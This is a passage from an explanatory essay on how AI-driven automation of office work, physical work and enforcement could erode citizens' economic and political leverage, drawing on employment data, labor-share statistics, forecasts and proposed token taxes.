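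It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for an earlier version of the finding, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors acknowledge that their data don't prove it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. These graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase.

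Both findings can be true. Suppose 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If 10 who would have become programmers work in care homes instead, there are 90 in exposed jobs and 110 in the others. Exposed jobs then employ 18% fewer young people than the others, although everyone has a job.

Experienced workers in exposed occupations may even have gained leverage. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) reports an analysis by the job site Indeed, which found that advertised pay in these occupations had risen 5.7% more than elsewhere since ChatGPT appeared, with the largest gains in senior roles. Part of this difference came from a shift toward senior jobs, and adjusting for seniority reduced it to 2.4%. Employers blamed AI for 116,175 announced US job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, but that is less than 0.1% of all jobs, and some employers probably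 cited AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

The labor share in US nonfarm businesses was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the decline therefore came before companies had tools like ChatGPT. These figures don't fit Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the share has been stable for over a century, though Kulveit and colleagues used a different data set.

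Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* lists other causes of the decline, including imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI may be adding to the decline without replacing anyone, because building data centers has been very profitable for technology companies, which employ few people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the employees. Workers have clearly lost bargaining power over the decades, but the record low is weak evidence that AI caused the loss.

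When pay falls, revenue from wage taxes falls almost immediately, because employers deduct them from each paycheck. Total revenue may not show this drop, since taxes on profits and on rising share prices can grow at the same time. Wage taxes haven't started to shrink across rich countries, where taxes on earnings mostly rose as a share of GDP in 2024, but national tax statistics appear a year or more late.

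### How fast governments respond

Governments can act quickly when a shock is sudden and visible. In March 2020 the United States enacted $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. Governments have been much slower when the damage was gradual. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* gives the example of Engel's Pause, the period from about 1790 to 1830 when British output per worker rose quickly but wages stagnated. Parliament did not pass an effective factory law until 1833.

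A slow loss of leverage may therefore be more dangerous than a fast one. If half of all office workers lost their jobs within a year, they would still have savings, professional networks and allies who still had jobs, and politicians would have to respond. If the same loss took twenty years of strong growth, no single year might be bad enough to force a response. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that prosperity could hide people's declining economic influence.

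### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Definition or condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* scenario (2025) | AI better than the best programmers in early 2027, and better than people at all mental work by the end of that year | AI greatly speeds up AI research. The authors' own median dates were later |
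| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (2026) | Median date of 2050 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100 |
| Douglas Elmendorf, economist (2026) | Significant job losses over a couple of decades, with most people finding new work | AI's effects so far predict very little |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | 0.7% fewer jobs in three years | Applies only to their own companies |

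The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed in April 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every four to four and a half months. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to doubt that AI's abilities will take until 2050 to arrive, but it is weak evidence of how fast companies will use those abilities.

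The economists expect much smaller effects. Elmendorf and two co-authors modeled a scenario in which AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any one time, roughly 2% of the labor force. A general strike by the other 98% could still be devastating. The executives forecast a 0.7% cut in employment over three years. At that rate, halving employment would take nearly three centuries, but they were predicting only the next three years and judging the systems available in early 2026.

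None of these forecasts gives a date for the loss of citizen leverage. The expert panel's definition leaves out physical work and the cost of AI, both of which matter for labor-replacing AI.

### Office work or physical work first

AI seems likely to replace office work before physical work. Software, marketing and banking jobs are among the most exposed to current AI, while nursing, cleaning and food preparation are among the least. If office work goes first, nurses, electricians and truck drivers could still stop the economy by striking after many office workers no longer could.

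If office work were automated before physical work, governments would lose tax revenue early, since the top tenth of US earners pay about 70% of federal income tax and most of them live on professional salaries. The people who lost their jobs would be educated, likely to vote and good at organizing, and they would share an interest with physical workers who expected to be next. This is probably the best order for keeping citizens' leverage, though displaced office workers looking for physical jobs would make strikers easier to replace.

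If robots replaced physical workers first, engineers, officials, judges and managers would keep their leverage. They are better paid than physical workers, and a government or employer could buy their loyalty, as post-communist autocracies seem to have done by giving professionals state jobs. A government would also have robots that could guard a port or break up a crowd.

### Production or enforcement first

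Rulers could also automate the police and army before or after the rest of the economy. The order matters because a ruler concedes when p × L > C, meaning that the expected loss from refusing exceeds the loss from conceding.

Suppose the health service costs 6% of output. If the ruler refuses to fund it, people can strike, with a 25% chance that the strike holds and cuts output by 40%. They can also try to overthrow the ruler, with a 10% chance of success, and the ruler counts being overthrown as losing all output. Each threat alone carries an expected loss of 10% of output, more than the service costs, so the ruler funds it.

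If AI replaces most workers but soldiers and police are still human, a strike might cut output by only 5%. The expected cost of a strike is then 1.25%, but the expected cost of a revolt is still 10%, so the ruler keeps paying. If AI automates enforcement first, the chance that a strike holds might fall to 5% and the chance of a successful revolt to 1%. The expected cost is then 2% for a strike and 1% for a revolt, so the ruler refuses to pay, even though the economy needs as many workers as before.

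If AI replaces production workers before police and soldiers, the police and soldiers keep the most leverage. They can demand rewards for themselves, but they also have jobless parents and children, which gives them a reason to defend public services. If AI replaces police and soldiers first, the people with the most leverage are those whose work is hard to check. An overseer can count how much cotton someone picks, but can't easily tell whether an unwilling engineer is doing her best. Better AI monitoring would weaken this protection too.

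Much of enforcement is office work, such as reading informants' reports. If AI replaces office work first, governments will be able to find organizers cheaply long before robots can arrest them. Citizens' leverage would then depend heavily on whether police officers were willing to make the arrests. Restrepo counts policing and national security among the work that AI would eventually take over in a growing economy, but his model doesn't predict when.

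### Is there a closing window?

Drago and Laine, like the token-tax paper, argue that people must win protections while governments still have a reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. A tax should therefore be easier to pass while the companies that would pay it are smaller.

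This claim is strongest where democratic institutions have weakened but still work. If citizens without leverage can't make a government keep its promises, a law they win today will fail later, but citizens can wait to win protections if laws and votes hold by themselves. In the middle case, an early law helps because blocking a change is easier than making one. If citizens' allies controlled only one chamber of a legislature, they couldn't pass a new tax on AI, but they could stop the other chamber from repealing an old one. Alaska's experience supports this, since its constitution still protects the Permanent Fund's principal while legislators have repeatedly cut the dividend.

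Anyone who acts early has the same advantage. People who want to tax AI wealth in California must first undo the constitutional ban that billionaires paid to put on the ballot.

Early rules may also address the wrong problem. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. Lawmakers had heavy steam engines in mind, but the law held back early cars until Parliament relaxed it in 1896. A token tax could also become outdated if companies stopped charging by the token. Its proponents designed it for a period when people still do most of the consumption, and set aside the more extreme case in which AI systems do.

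There is little evidence on which to base early rules, and it is easy to misread. The token-tax paper claims that unemployment in exposed entry-level jobs has risen by 16%, but the research it cites found a 16% relative fall in employment. As the example of the programmers and care workers shows, such a fall need not leave anyone unemployed.

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to pass a law now that takes effect only if a chosen measure crosses a threshold. Casar's bill ties its tax rate to unemployment, but that could easily be the wrong trigger. People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so AI could eliminate many jobs without triggering the higher tax. In November 2026, for example, employers cut 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4% because people had left the labor force, according to Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest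 Evidence*. A trigger based on the labor share would catch such job losses, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises that figure, most recently for every year back to 2021.

The labor share of income has been falling for about half a century, and elections haven't reversed the decline. Some people still doubt that the window will close, because voters may react as their share falls. Jason Draho, a strategist at the bank UBS, told The Wall Street Journal that politics would "push back" and limit the decline. Frustration over wages helped Democrats win the 2026 midterm elections.

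The case for acting early is strongest for measures that would be useful whether or not AI replaces most workers, such as secret ballots, independent courts and benefits that officials can't withhold from critics. Large taxes designed for an economy without workers are harder to justify now, since nobody knows what that economy will look like.

### Warning signs

Some signs of lost leverage are measurable:

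| Sign | Reading so far | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a strike | Hyundai put its lost sales from the 2026 strike at over 1 trillion won | Similar strikes cost employers much less |
| Share of tax revenue from workers | Income tax and social contributions supply 63.5% in the US | A steady fall, even if total revenue grows |
| Labor share | 53.0% of US nonfarm business output | A faster fall in the industries that use AI most |
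| Jobs for young workers in exposed occupations | 19% below less exposed peers | The gap spreads to experienced workers |
| People needed to keep order | Armies and police forces still depend on recruits | Governments cut staff without losing control |
| Officials' power over benefits | Fixed rules for many pensions, yearly votes on Alaska's dividend | Governments make payments depend on political behavior |

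The most direct measure of workers' leverage would be the cost of a general strike, but no government publishes an estimate. Economists could make one from past stoppages. Britain's output fell by about a fifth in April 2020, when the government closed much of the economy, and a similar shutdown that reduced output far less would suggest the country needed its workers less. Strikes by single groups of workers are more frequent and easier to compare. If US East and Gulf Coast dockworkers struck again when their contract expires in 2030, and the ports still moved most of their cargo, that would be clearer evidence of lost leverage than a small fall in labor's share of income.
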